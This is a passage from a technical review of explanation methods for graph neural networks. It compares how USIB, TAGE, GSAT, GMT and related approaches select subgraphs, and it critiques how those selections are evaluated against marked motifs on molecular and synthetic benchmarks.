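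Few embeddings will meet the necessity condition. The encoder computes Z from G deterministically, so Z can be necessary only if all graphs with the same label have the same embedding. Contrastive learning largely trains the encoder to give different graphs different embeddings, even when they share a label. Distinguishing all 4,337 molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset takes 8.4 nats of information, while a two-valued label provides at most 0.69.

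Suppose graphs combine a house or a ring motif with a tree or a ladder base, all four combinations are equally common, and the motif determines the label. An embedding Z that records both parts is sufficient but not necessary, because it includes the base, which provides no information about the label. The motif and the base each provide 0.69 nats about Z, so USIB's objective does not favor the motif. This is correct if the aim is to explain the embedding, but it would mislead a chemist who wanted to know what determines the label.

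### A judge that uses labels

Zheng and colleagues tested USIB on two sets of molecules (Mutagenicity and NCI1), on PROTEINS, and on BA3, a set of 3,000 artificial graphs, each with a house, a cycle or a grid attached to a random base. They explained three encoders that shared an architecture but were trained differently. Infograph maximises the mutual information between a graph's embedding and the vectors of its parts. GCL uses contrastive learning with random alterations to the graphs, and ADGCL learns which alterations to make.

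The selections were evaluated by running the encoder on the selected subgraphs alone and training a new logistic classifier, with labels, on the resulting embeddings. This was repeated with 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the edges kept, and the reported score is the area under the accuracy curve. For BA3, the evaluation also included recall, the share of the motif's edges that ranked among the top five.

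The table gives the results for Infograph as percentages. The gradient methods measure how strongly each edge affects the length of the embedding vector. The methods that use labels, which include GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, explain a classifier trained on top of the encoder.

| Test | USIB | Best gradient method | Best method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity, accuracy | 69.6 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
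| NCI1, accuracy | 56.7 | 54.8 | 59.9 |
| PROTEINS, accuracy | 64.5 | 63.3 | 66.3 |
| BA3, accuracy | 92.6 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
| BA3, recall of motif edges | 27.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 |

On BA3, USIB beat the gradient methods by 10 to 12 points of accuracy for all three encoders. On the real datasets, its lead was never much above 2 points, about as large as the spread between runs. The best method that used labels beat USIB for all three encoders on PROTEINS and for two of the three on NCI1.

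An average BA3 graph has 29.5 edges, so five edges picked at random would recover about 17% of the motif. The gradient methods did little better than this for Infograph. USIB clearly did better, but its 27% recall means finding fewer than two edges of a six-edge house motif. The classifier still performed well on Infograph's embeddings with only 30% of the edges kept. Zheng and colleagues suggest that node features repeat information in the edges. If so, a selected subgraph can give high accuracy while missing most of the motif.

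USIB trains without labels, but its explanations are scored by how well a newly trained classifier can separate the labeled classes using the subgraphs' embeddings. This score doesn't measure whether a subgraph's embedding resembles Z. The encoder could move the embedding of every subgraph far from the original, and accuracy would stay perfect as long as the classes stayed apart. In the example with motifs and bases, a selector that returned the base would score no better than chance, even though half of the information in the embedding is about the base.

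The same problem affects a second experiment, which Zheng and colleagues offer as support for the theorem. They found that when an encoder's embeddings gave high classification accuracy, its explanations also had high accuracy. Both accuracies measure how well the encoder separates the classes, so some correlation was likely however well the selector worked.

The pictures of BA3 graphs are better evidence that USIB responds to the encoder. USIB selected edges mostly in the random base when Infograph was untrained, and its selection shifted to the house motif after training. A selector that did not depend on the encoder would have chosen the same edges both times. But the comparison covers only a handful of graphs.

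Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that USIB scores edges independently, so the subgraph it selects may be disconnected. *Score-Based Explainability for Graph Representations* (Hajiramezanali et al., 2024) addresses this with grXAI, a wrapper that adapts existing explainers to embeddings and returns connected subgraphs.

### Running the encoder on the subgraph

USIB never runs the explained encoder on a subgraph while training its selector. It uses an additional network f with its own weights, so I(Z; S) reflects the information about Z that f can extract from S. Suppose every house in the data was attached to a tree and the encoder responded only to houses. The network f could match the trees to the embeddings just as well, so USIB might select a tree that the encoder never used. USIB may also miss something the encoder does use, because f contains a different type of GNN with half the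 encoder's width.

TAGE, the method of Xie and colleagues, avoids the second network by running the encoder E on both the graph and the subgraph. It trains the selector to

maximise I(c ⊗ E(G); c ⊗ E(S)),

where c is a vector of weights, one for each entry of the embedding, and ⊗ multiplies entry by entry. The loss rewards a high dot product between a graph's embedding and that of its own subgraph, and a low one between embeddings from different graphs. Size and entropy terms like PGExplainer's limit the selection.

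The vector c specifies which parts of the embedding to explain. During training, TAGE draws c at random, with most entries close to zero. To explain a prediction, TAGE calculates how strongly each entry of the embedding raises the probability of the predicted class and uses the positive values as c. For the head that used only the third entry of ethanol's embedding, c would be zero except in that entry. The selector takes c as an input, so one trained selector can work with many heads.

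To test whether the selected part was necessary for the prediction, Xie and colleagues removed it and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. On molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV, the fall was 0.60 for TAGE and 0.47 for PGExplainer. TAGE also led on three other sets of molecules, though barely on one. When Xie and colleagues trained PGExplainer on one task and used it on another, its score dropped to about zero or below. For a protein dataset with 121 tasks, they estimated that TAGE would need 0.8 days of computing in total and PGExplainer 10.7 days.

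Surprisingly, a selector trained without the task can beat one trained for it. Xie and colleagues attribute this to prediction heads that are not injective, which means they can give the same output for different embeddings. A subgraph can then reproduce the prediction even if its embedding is very different from the original. Matching the embeddings is a stricter requirement and gives the selector more to learn from.

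The margins warrant some caution because the scores varied widely between molecules, with standard deviations of about 0.3 on most of these datasets. Xie and colleagues also reported only the better of each method's scores for the positive and negative classes, after finding that the learned baselines often explained just one class well.

Without a prediction head, the user has to supply c. Xie and colleagues showed examples for single entries of the embedding, chosen for their large values. Papanikou and Pitoura (2026), in *TACENR*, therefore class TAGE as a method that explains dimensions of an embedding, not the embedding as a whole. A highlighted ring that explains one entry is of little use to someone who does not know what that entry represents.

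### Which neighbours would change?

Kang, Han and Park (2024), in *UNR-Explainer*, use a criterion that needs neither labels nor a choice of dimensions. They explain the embeddings of single nodes, such as papers in a citation network, and count a change as meaningful if it alters which other nodes are closest. Recommendation and clustering often depend on these neighbours. The importance of a subgraph S is

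|N(G) \ N(G − S)| / k,

where N(G) is the set of the k nodes nearest to the target in the embedding space, N(G − S) is the same set after S has lost its edges or had them weakened, and the backslash removes from the first set whatever is also in the second. A value of 1 means that all k neighbours are new. This is a counterfactual explanation, because it identifies edges without which the result would have been different.

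The method searches for such a subgraph with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of choices and returns more often to those that gave good results. It starts at the target node and adds connected edges step by step, recording the importance of each candidate. With probability 0.2 it jumps back to the target and tries another direction, because it would otherwise favour long chains over the target's immediate surroundings. It stops when the importance reaches 1 or the steps run out, and returns the smallest of the best candidates.

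On Cora, a citation network, the subgraphs selected by UNR-Explainer had an average importance of 0.96 with 3.8 edges, compared with 0.48 and 5.4 edges for TAGE. This comparison favours UNR-Explainer, which maximises importance directly, while TAGE looks for a subgraph that preserves the embedding. But deleting about two random edges next to the target node gave an importance of 0.66, so TAGE's subgraphs on Cora were less necessary to the node's position than a random choice of its own edges.

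TAGE's scores also differed widely on BA-Shapes, an artificial graph with planted house-shaped subgraphs. Xie and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.999 for a network trained with labels. Kang and colleagues found that, for encoders trained without labels, only 42% of what TAGE selected belonged to the houses. The two measures differ, so these figures can't show exactly how much worse TAGE does without labels, but its success on a labelled model clearly did not guarantee success on unlabelled ones here.

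Importance also has weaknesses. A small movement can replace every neighbour in a crowded region of the embedding space, while a large one may replace none in a sparse region. Kang and colleagues also recompute all embeddings after the deletion, so the neighbours may change because they moved, not because the target did. The practical effects in their tests were mixed. On Cora, the share of the 20 nearest nodes that belonged to the target's cluster fell from 87% to 32%, but their measure of changes in predicted links reached only 0.05.

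These methods all assume that the explanation is a set of edges, but TACENR, by Papanikou and Pitoura, uses ordinary features instead. For a given target node, it takes the nodes with the most and the least similar embeddings and fits a linear model that predicts the similarity from features such as a node's attributes, its number of connections and its distance from the target. The features with the most weight are the explanation. For GNNs, the most influential features included the average number of connections that a node's neighbours have. This average describes the whole neighbourhood, so highlighting a few edges would not convey it. Papanikou and Pitoura still describe explaining node embeddings as underexplored.

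### A selector that shapes the embedding

A selector can also help train the encoder. *Let Invariant Rationale Discovery Inspire Graph Contrastive Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces RGCL, which trains a selector to choose which nodes the altered copies of a graph should keep, because random alterations can delete the part that matters. For example, if a molecule is toxic because of its cyano group (a carbon triple-bonded to a nitrogen), deleting that group produces a copy that lacks the cause of the toxicity.

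The selector scores every node, and RGCL draws two samples of nodes according to these scores. One loss makes the embeddings of the two samples similar to each other and different from those of other graphs. A second loss pushes them away from the embedding of a "complement", which RGCL samples with the scores reversed. Li and colleagues recommend keeping about 80% of the nodes in each sample, so despite its name, the complement shares at least 60% of the graph's nodes with the selection.

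The selector improved the encoder. After pre-training on two million unlabelled molecules and fine-tuning on eight labelled datasets, its average AUC was 73.2%, compared with 70.8% when Li and colleagues replaced the selector with random deletion. *Rethinking Dimensional Rationale in Graph Contrastive Learning from Causal Perspective* (2023) objects that removing or reweighting parts of a graph can make embeddings harder to tell apart, and looks for rationales among the dimensions of the embedding instead.

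RGCL's scores are harder to read as an explanation. On images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, the strokes scored highest, the area right beside them lowest, and the empty margin in between. Li and colleagues explain that a node beside a stroke could turn a 1 into a 7, while margin nodes are harmless and make the copies more varied. A middling score marks a node that is useful for training but doesn't help identify the digit.

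On Mutag, Li and colleagues compared the selector's top-scoring atoms with those marked by two chemists and found a precision of 78.9%. However, they switch the selector off before fine-tuning, so the encoder then receives every atom at full weight. The highlighted atoms show what the selector preserved during pre-training, but the final embedding can depend on any part of the molecule.

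## Do selected subgraphs match the answer where it is known?

The main evidence for selectors comes from tests on graphs where the right subgraph is already known. For example, RGCL's selector was checked against atoms that two chemists had marked in Mutag. Training does not use the marks, so a good match means the selector found the pattern from the graphs and their labels alone.

Miao and colleagues tested GSAT's selections on four datasets.

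| Dataset | Graphs | Label | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | A random base with a motif attached | House or five-node cycle | The motif |
| Mutag | Molecules | Causes mutations or not | NO2 and NH2 groups in mutagenic molecules |
| MNIST-75sp | Images of handwritten digits, cut into patches | The digit | Patches that contain part of the digit |
| Spurious-Motif | A tree, ladder or wheel with a motif attached | Cycle, house or crane | The motif |

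In the two artificial sets, the motif is the right answer because the designers made the label depend on it. The marks on Mutag come from chemistry and cover only some of the molecules. Miao and colleagues therefore scored explanations only on mutagenic molecules that contain one of the two chemical groups. They used 80% of the dataset for training and 20% for validation, so they apparently tested on molecules they had already used to develop the model.

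In MNIST-75sp, every patch of the digit counts as correct, whether or not it helps to tell that digit from others. The empty left side of a 3 distinguishes it from an 8, but selecting that area would lower the score.

In Spurious-Motif, b is again the share of a motif's training graphs that have its usual base, and the other two bases split the rest equally. At b = 1/3, the base is unrelated to the label. At b = 0.9, each of the other two bases appears in only 5% of the motif's training graphs. The test graphs combine motifs and bases at random, so a model that relies on the base alone gets one in three right.

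### How the AUC works

The AUC again measures recovery. It is the share of pairs of a correct and an incorrect edge in which the selector ranks the correct edge higher. A graph with a six-edge house and 20 other edges has 120 such pairs. If the selector ranks five house edges above all 20 other edges and the sixth below them, it orders 100 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 83%.

The AUC depends only on the order of the edge scores. If every house edge scored 0.71 and every other edge 0.70, the AUC would be 100%, although a soft mask would pass the base to the encoder almost as strongly as the house. GSAT's edge scores average 74% on BA-2Motifs. Even if a fifth of the edges belonged to the motif and all of these scored 1, the base edges would still average about two-thirds.

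The AUC can also be high when the top of the ranking is wrong. Suppose a graph has five correct edges and 100 others, and ten of the others outrank all five correct ones. The AUC is still 90%, but the top five edges are all wrong. Siemens' *Demystifying GNN Explanations* (2021), a set of slides, warns that the AUC is too optimistic for unbalanced data like this.

### GSAT's results

The table gives the AUC as a percentage, averaged over ten runs with GIN as the network. GraphMask is a post-hoc explainer that learns which messages between nodes a trained network does not need.

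| Method | BA-2Motifs | Mutag | MNIST-75sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 67.4 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| PGExplainer | 84.6 | 60.9 | 69.3 |
| GraphMask | 92.5 | 62.2 | 73.1 |
| IB-subgraph | 86.1 | 91.0 | 51.2 |
| DIR | 82.8 | 64.4 | 32.4 |
| GSAT | 98.7 | 99.6 | 83.4 |

GSAT came first on all three datasets, and its results varied by about one point or less between runs. These are strong results for a method that learned from labels alone. GNNExplainer reached only 74.2% on BA-2Motifs and 72.7% on Mutag, even in earlier work with a selected network.

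The scores in the table are not fully comparable, because the post-hoc methods and GSAT explained different networks. Some of the post-hoc methods' scores may be low because the networks they explained had learned other cues.

### Accuracy and recovery come apart

IB-subgraph classified 93.1% of the digits in MNIST-75sp correctly, compared with 95.7% for GIN without a selector. Its AUC was 51.2%, so it ranked edges no better than random when measured against the official edge labels. DIR's AUC was 32.4%, so it tended to rank the background above the digit, yet it still classified 88.5% of the digits correctly. A digit's outline can be worked out from the background around it, so good accuracy is not evidence that a selector has found what people would call the digit.

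Spurious-Motif is more revealing because its random test graphs show whether the prediction depends on the base. Each cell gives the AUC, then the accuracy, in percent. In the last row, GSAT started from a GIN already trained to classify whole graphs.

| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN without a selector | – / 39.9 | – / 39.0 | – / 38.6 |
| IB-subgraph | 57.3 / 54.4 | 62.9 / 48.5 | 47.3 / 46.2 |
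| DIR | 78.2 / 45.5 | 77.7 / 41.1 | 49.1 / 37.6 |
| GSAT | 78.5 / 52.7 | 74.1 / 49.1 | 72.0 / 44.2 |
| GSAT, pre-trained start | 85.6 / 46.6 | 85.6 / 41.3 | 83.6 / 39.7 |

(Miao and colleagues report GSAT's result at b = 0.5 twice. The other AUC, from their test of the noise, is 79.8%.)

A model that recognised the motif and ignored the base would score close to 100% at every value of b. These models all score well below that, and they get worse as the bias grows. At b = 0.9, DIR was no more accurate than a GIN without a selector, even though DIR swaps complements during training to stop the model from relying on the base.

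DIR's results depend partly on the network, so Miao and colleagues repeated the test with DIR's original network. DIR's accuracy was 45.5%, 43.4% and 39.9% at the three levels of bias, and GSAT's was 53.3%, 56.5% and 53.1%. Ordinary training gave 39.7%, 38.9% and 33.6%, the last about the same as guessing. GSAT's accuracy no longer fell as the bias rose, which is real progress. But a model would get 53% if it recognised the motif in about 30% of the graphs and guessed the rest. GSAT therefore fell far short of the complete removal of misleading patterns that Miao and colleagues' theorem guarantees under ideal conditions.

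The edge ranking was also weaker than one might expect from an AUC in the seventies. In the same experiment at b = 0.9, about two of GSAT's five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif, compared with one for DIR.

Starting from a pre-trained GIN (bottom row of the table) gave the best AUC at every level of bias but lowered GSAT's accuracy each time. At b = 0.9, the selector ranked motif edges above other edges in 84% of comparisons, but the predictions were only about one point more accurate than those of a GIN with no selector. This is probably because the network had learned to rely on the base before it had a selector, and the base edges still reached it. Poor recognition of the motifs would also lower accuracy, but it would not explain why accuracy fell as the ranking improved.

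With PNA, the more expressive network, GSAT reached an AUC of 88.7% at b = 0.9. Its accuracy was 57.0%, compared with 61.4% for PNA alone.

### Marking against the wrong answer

Scoring explanations by AUC assumes that a good explanation of the model looks like the marked subgraph. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) challenged this assumption in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) recounts several of their objections, including that the model may use a default answer, that the evidence may be redundant, and that the answers may be too easy to find.

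A model choosing between two labels only has to recognise one of them. On BA-2Motifs, where the labels are "house" and "cycle", it can learn to recognise houses and answer "cycle" whenever it finds none. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) reports a model that does this. The network allows each node only a few possible states, and after training, small decision trees with readable rules replace its neural components. The rules covered only houses. For a graph with a cycle, the marked answer is the cycle, but this model answered "cycle" because there was no house, and no set of edges in the graph shows that.

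Other networks may behave differently on BA-2Motifs. GSAT could not have reached 98.7% if its selector had found only houses, because it would have missed half the motifs. The selector must also respond to cycles, although the prediction head may not need them.

In real data too, the answer can depend on what is absent. On PROTEINS, Müller and colleagues found that their model ignores how the parts of the protein are connected. It counts the nodes of certain structural types and answers "enzyme" if there are not too many. The counted nodes, which are the obvious ones to highlight, are therefore evidence against that answer.

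Redundant evidence causes a different problem, because the score penalises a selector for leaving out bonds the model doesn't need. Suppose a molecule has two nitro groups and either one is enough for the model to predict "mutagenic". If each group has two marked bonds and the molecule has 20 other bonds, a selector that ranks one group at the top and the other at random gets an AUC of 75% on average.

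A model may also need only part of a motif. A house is a square with a triangle on top, and *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that these parts predict the label about as well as the whole house. An explainer may therefore be right about the model when it highlights only the triangle, and highlighting the whole house may include edges that the model never uses.

*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) notes that some benchmarks are so easy that even a random node or edge recovers the correct subgraph. It also tested eight leading explainers, which failed on graphs where the correct subgraph was large. High scores on small planted motifs may therefore be weak evidence that an explainer works on tasks where the answer is spread over much of the graph.

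For molecules, the annotations themselves may be wrong. Müller and colleagues question whether the nitro group is the correct answer for their mutagenicity data. GSAT's selector agrees with the annotators on Mutag, scoring 99.6%, but a chemist would need separate evidence to conclude that the marked groups cause the mutations.

Some evidence supports scoring explainers by the marks. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared two scores for explainers on two artificial datasets and one set of molecules. One measured agreement with the marks, and the other combined tests of sufficiency and necessity on the model itself. The two scores were strongly correlated. The marks are therefore a reasonable way to rank explainers on datasets like these, where the model has few cues other than the motif. The result is less reassuring for data with a misleading base, which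 gives the model another cue to use.

### Scoring an explanation by training on it

Another approach tests whether an explanation is useful for training, without comparing it to the marked subgraph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) removes edges, retrains the model and measures how informative the removed edges were. Its comparisons include the marked subgraphs, so readers can check whether the official answer is useful to the model.

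*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) tests the trained model on data that differ from its training data. A model that concentrates on the pattern that causes a label should predict labels more accurately on the new data than one that concentrates on a coincidental pattern, which may no longer go with the label.

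For one of their datasets, they divided molecules into four groups by weight, trained on one group and tested on the other three. The procedure has several steps:

- Train an ordinary GNN on one group and run an explainer on it.
- Keep the 30% of nodes with the highest scores in each graph.
- Find the connected pattern that occurs most often among these nodes, and mark every place where it appears.
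- Train a new GNN that is penalised for relying on unmarked nodes.
- Compare the two networks on the groups they were not trained on.

The new network's loss is

cross-entropy + λ Σ_v a_v ( Σ_c ∂ log ŷ_c / ∂x_v )²,

where a_v is 1 for an unmarked node and 0 for a marked one, x_v stands for the node's features, ŷ_c is the predicted probability of class c, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the prediction from reacting to small changes in unmarked nodes, but it does not remove them from the graph. The result is the Explanation-Generalization Score,

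EGS = 100% × (A_guided − A_plain) / A_plain,

where A is accuracy on the unfamiliar groups, averaged over the classes. If guidance raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models on two sets of molecules and two artificial datasets with triangles or pentagons as the motif. Using four types of GNN, they compared guidance from eight post-hoc explainers with guidance from the correct subgraphs and with no guidance. When the correct subgraphs guided a GAT network, the score was positive in all 32 cases in their main table, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%.

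This supports the idea behind the score, but the figures probably overstate the benefit of guidance. Each one is the best result among the three groups left for testing. Even if guidance made no difference and each result was equally likely to rise or fall, the best of three independent results would be positive seven times out of eight. In the two sets of molecules, the researchers had also removed every molecule whose label disagreed with the marks, so the marked groups matched the labels perfectly in the remaining data but not in the original data.

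The scores for explainers were less convincing. On the triangle data, many explainers scored exactly zero because the most common pattern was a chain of three nodes. Such chains occur almost everywhere, so the procedure marked every node and the penalty had no effect. These zeros reflect how the procedure extracts patterns, and not necessarily how good the explanations are. On the mutagenicity data, most explainers scored above zero but well below the correct subgraphs, and Input×Gradient made the model worse on two of the four groups. A poor score can also be due to the network, since even correct subgraphs scored below zero on two groups of another molecular dataset when the network was GIN.

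Zhang and colleagues use the score to test whether an explanation identifies the cause of the label, so it makes sense to penalise misleading patterns. But if a model relies on tree-shaped bases and an explainer correctly highlights the trees, training on the trees will probably give a bad score, even though the explainer has exposed the model's fault. None of the eight explainers was a selector trained with its encoder, so the experiment also does not show how GSAT or DIR would perform.

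### From the selector to the encoder

A high AUC is good evidence that the selector can find the marked pattern in graphs like those in the test. That may be most of what matters to a scientist who wants to know which parts of a graph go with a label. But a high AUC is evidence about the encoder only if we have a separate reason to think the encoder uses the marked pattern and little else. GSAT's accuracy on Spurious-Motif shows that the encoder may not do so even when the AUC is above 80%.

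One way to look for such a reason is to compare the AUC with a test of how the model's output responds to the selected subgraph. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) argues that if an explanation does well on one and badly on the other, the GNN has probably learned something different from what the annotators intended. The comparison can therefore reveal that a benchmark's annotations are wrong for that model, which the AUC alone would not reveal.

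A more direct solution is to decide in advance what the model will use. Zhao et al. (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, built MixMotif, a dataset in which they can control how closely each motif is associated with a particular base. They trained a GNN on biased data so that it would learn the bias, then checked whether explainers revealed it. A good explanation here has to include the base, which would count as an error on Spurious-Motif. PGExplainer, which had recovered planted motifs fairly well in other tests, often failed to explain the biased model faithfully.

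## What can the encoder use that the selected subgraph does not show?

When GSAT started from a pre-trained model, its selector ranked the motif edges in Spurious-Motif well, but on the most biased version GSAT predicted barely better than a network with no selector. This is probably because information from the unselected part of the graph can still reach the embedding through several routes despite the mask. Developers can block most of these routes, though this sometimes lowers accuracy. Some properties, such as the number of atoms in a molecule, are not contained in any small subgraph, so no highlighted subgraph can show that a model relies on them.

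### Many weak edges can outweigh a few strong ones

Suppose a node receives messages along twelve edges. The selector gives two of them a score of 0.95 and the other ten a score of 0.3, and the drawing shows only those two. If the network adds up its weighted messages, the ten hidden edges carry a total weight of 10 × 0.3 = 3.0, while the two visible edges carry 2 × 0.95 = 1.9, or only 39% of the total.

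A second round of message passing lowers the share of the weight carried by visible edges alone. The weight of a message that travels along two edges is the product of their scores. If every node has the same mix of edges, paths made only of visible edges carry 1.9² = 3.61 of the total 4.9² = 24.01, or 15%. The other 85% travels along at least one hidden edge.

GSAT's loss makes the imbalance larger, because it pushes the weight of any edge that doesn't affect the prediction towards 0.7. Ten such edges would have a total weight of 7.0.

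These totals measure what can reach the encoder, but it may use less. The ten hidden messages may all be alike and contain little information, or the encoder may have learned to ignore them, but a user can't tell from the drawing whether either is true.

GSAT keeps its soft mask after training, so the sum applies to the predictions that users receive. *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes GSAT and similar models as weighting messages by the scores themselves.

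### Atoms that stay when their bonds are cut

In GSAT, Miao and colleagues multiply the adjacency matrix by the mask and leave the node features unchanged. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the selected subgraph is (X, A_c) and the complement is (X, A_s). A_c and A_s divide the edges between them, but both subgraphs keep X, the features of all nodes.

Even a hard mask doesn't solve this if the network then pools over all nodes. In the toy version of ethanol, suppose the mask keeps only the O–H bond. The two carbons receive no messages, so each still has the vector (1, 0, 0) after two rounds, while the oxygen and the hydrogen each have (0, 2, 2). The average over all four atoms is (0.5, 1, 1). Methanol, which has one fewer carbon, gives (0.33, 1.33, 1.33) under the same mask. Both drawings highlight the same O–H bond, but the prediction head can compute the number of carbons from the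 embedding.

Alcohols with long carbon chains dissolve poorly in water, so counting carbons would help a model predict solubility. If the explanation highlighted only the O–H bond, a chemist could easily conclude that the model had not used the chain, even if it had.

The leak is smaller when all nodes have the same features, as in many artificial datasets. The only information the encoder can then get from the leftover nodes is their number.

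Pooling over the oxygen and hydrogen alone would give (0, 2, 2) for both molecules. This holds only if the encoder starts from the original features. Some models save computation by giving the encoder the node vectors that the selector has already calculated. After the selector's two rounds on the complete molecule, the oxygen's vector is (3, 3, 2) in ethanol and (2, 3, 2) in methanol. Cutting the C–O bond at this stage does not remove the information about the carbons that the oxygen's vector already contains. GSAT uses the same GNN for both passes but avoids this problem because its second pass starts again from the original features.

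Some networks also add a virtual node, connected to every other node, to help information travel across large graphs. If those connections have no mask, they carry information from the complement to the selected nodes in two steps.

### A graph that never occurs

Soft weights cause another problem, which Chen and colleagues analyse mathematically. If a score is the probability of keeping an edge, then a set of scores describes many possible subgraphs, each with its own probability. The prediction that matches this description is the average of the predictions for those subgraphs:

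F = Σ f(G_S) × P(G_S),

where the sum covers every subgraph G_S. Chen and colleagues call this average the subgraph multilinear extension. Calculating it exactly for a graph with 20 edges would take about a million runs of the network, so existing models run the network once on a graph whose edges have the average weights. That graph is not one of the possible subgraphs, because in each of those an edge is either present or absent.

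The two calculations can differ. For example, let f = (a + b)², where a and b are the weights of two edges, each kept with probability 0.5. Using the average weights gives (0.5 + 0.5)² = 1. The four equally likely subgraphs give 0, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.5.

The gap comes from the squared terms in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b². The term 2ab averages 0.5 either way because the two edges are independent. For a², using the average weight gives 0.5² = 0.25, but an edge that is either present or absent has a² = a, which averages 0.5. The gap for an edge with score p is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is 0.5, so a model that leaves many edges with scores near 0.5 will have a large gap.

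Squares like these are common in message passing. In two rounds, a node's message can travel along an edge to a neighbour and back, which multiplies it by that edge's weight twice. Chen and colleagues prove that the two calculations differ for a GNN with more than one round, even if this multiplication is its only nonlinear function. Nonlinear layers can increase the gap. In the paper's illustration, most of the probability is on house-shaped subgraphs, but the network classifies the averaged graph as "cycle".

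The same gap affects training. The selector learns from the loss, so if the loss comes from a graph that misrepresents the possible subgraphs, the selector adjusts its scores in the wrong direction. This criticism applies less directly to GSAT than to models with no randomness, because GSAT samples weights during training. But at its usual temperature, many of those weights fall between 0 and 1, so its encoder learns from something between sampled subgraphs and averaged ones.

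Chen and colleagues tested how much GSAT's output depends on its scores. They replaced the scores with random ones that had the same mean and spread before the sigmoid function, then measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, the probabilities moved only a third to a half as far as when predictions were averaged over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs. GSAT's predictions therefore depend rather weakly on which edges the selector favours. This would be expected if much of the information reached the encoder regardless of the scores, but the test does not show how the information gets there.

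### Sampling instead of averaging

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Graph Multilinear neT (GMT), has two versions. GMT-lin applies the edge scores in only one round of message passing. This avoids multiplying a score by itself, so the two calculations agree for a network without other nonlinear steps.

GMT-lin makes the scores more accurate as probabilities, but it also gives the encoder freer access to the graph outside the selected subgraph, by a route described above. Its unweighted rounds use the complete graph, so in ethanol the oxygen would collect information about the carbon next to it at full strength.

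GMT-sam draws several subgraphs in which every edge is either present or absent, runs the network on each, and averages the predictions. To train the selector, it combines Gumbel-softmax with a "straight-through" estimator, which uses the hard choices to make the prediction and smooth weights to calculate the gradient. Chen and colleagues prove that for two labels, t samples bring the average within ε of the exact value with a probability of at least

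1 − exp(−tε²/4).

Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% probability would take about 1,200 samples. With 100 samples, the guaranteed probability is only 22%. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, so the experiments are a better guide to what a small number of samples achieves.

The table gives the results on Spurious-Motif with GIN as the network. Each cell contains the AUC for motif edges and then the prediction accuracy, in percent. As before, b is the strength of the misleading link between motif and base.

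| Method | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 74.5 / 47.5 | 73.0 / 43.6 | 65.3 / 45.4 |
| GMT-lin | 76.1 / 47.7 | 76.5 / 53.1 | 80.6 / 46.2 |
| GMT-sam | 85.5 / 60.1 | 84.7 / 54.3 | 73.5 / 55.8 |

Sampling improved both measures at every level of bias. The accuracy gain tells us more about what the encoder uses, because a model that relies on the base does badly on the test graphs. At b = 0.9, GMT-lin raised the AUC by 15 points but accuracy by only about one, while GMT-sam raised the AUC by 8 points and accuracy by 10. We would expect this pattern if GMT-lin's unweighted rounds let information about the base through, but the spread between runs was 4 to 6 points of accuracy, so the evidence is only suggestive.

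The comparison may overstate GMT's advantage somewhat, because GSAT did worse here than in Miao and colleagues' own tests. There it reached an AUC of 72.0% at b = 0.9 and an accuracy of 52.7% at b = 0.5, which GMT-sam beats by under 2 points and about 7 points, respectively. The result with PNA, the more expressive network, is more convincing. At b = 0.9, GSAT lowered PNA's accuracy from 61.4% with no selector to 51.5%, while GMT-sam raised it to 67.9%.

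Chen and colleagues tested GMT on 12 benchmarks and reported that it beat earlier methods by up to 10%. The accuracy gains were much smaller on datasets without a planted bias. GMT-sam beat GSAT by half a point on film reviews converted to graphs and by about one point of AUC on molecules labelled by whether they inhibit HIV.

After training with samples, Chen and colleagues train, without sampling, a new classifier for the finished selector. The sampling therefore improves the selector's scores, but the classifier that makes the final predictions does not average over sampled subgraphs.

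### When the only faithful explanation is the whole graph

An ordinary GNN has no selector to keep the complement out. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) prove that for many of these networks a perfectly faithful explanation is useless.

Their theorem concerns injective networks, which never give two different inputs the same output. Researchers often want a GNN to be as close to injective as possible, because a network that cannot distinguish two graphs cannot give them different labels. A GNN also needs to be injective to match the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart.

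An explanation of a prediction about a whole graph can be both strictly sufficient and strictly necessary only if it is the whole graph, according to the theorem. An explanation is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph alters the predicted probability, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation alters it. The only changes allowed are removals from the graph, and a change in the probability counts even if the label stays the same.

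The proof idea is to delete an edge that the explanation leaves out. The explanation stays intact, but an injective network gives the altered graph a different output, so the explanation was not strictly sufficient. This rules out every explanation smaller than the full graph. The full graph passes because its complement is empty and deleting any part of it changes the output.

The toy network behaves this way on ethanol. In the earlier example, deleting the C–C or O–H bond changed ethanol's embedding. Deleting the C–O bond also changes it, from (3.25, 2, 1.25) to (2, 1, 1). Since every bond affects the embedding, an explanation that omits any bond fails the strict test.

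For a prediction about a single node, the strictly faithful explanation is everything within L edges of it, where L is the number of rounds of message passing, because messages from further away cannot reach the node in L rounds. In both cases the explanation does not depend on the network's trained weights. Two networks that make opposite predictions about ethanol would have the same explanation, so a user would learn nothing about either network from it.

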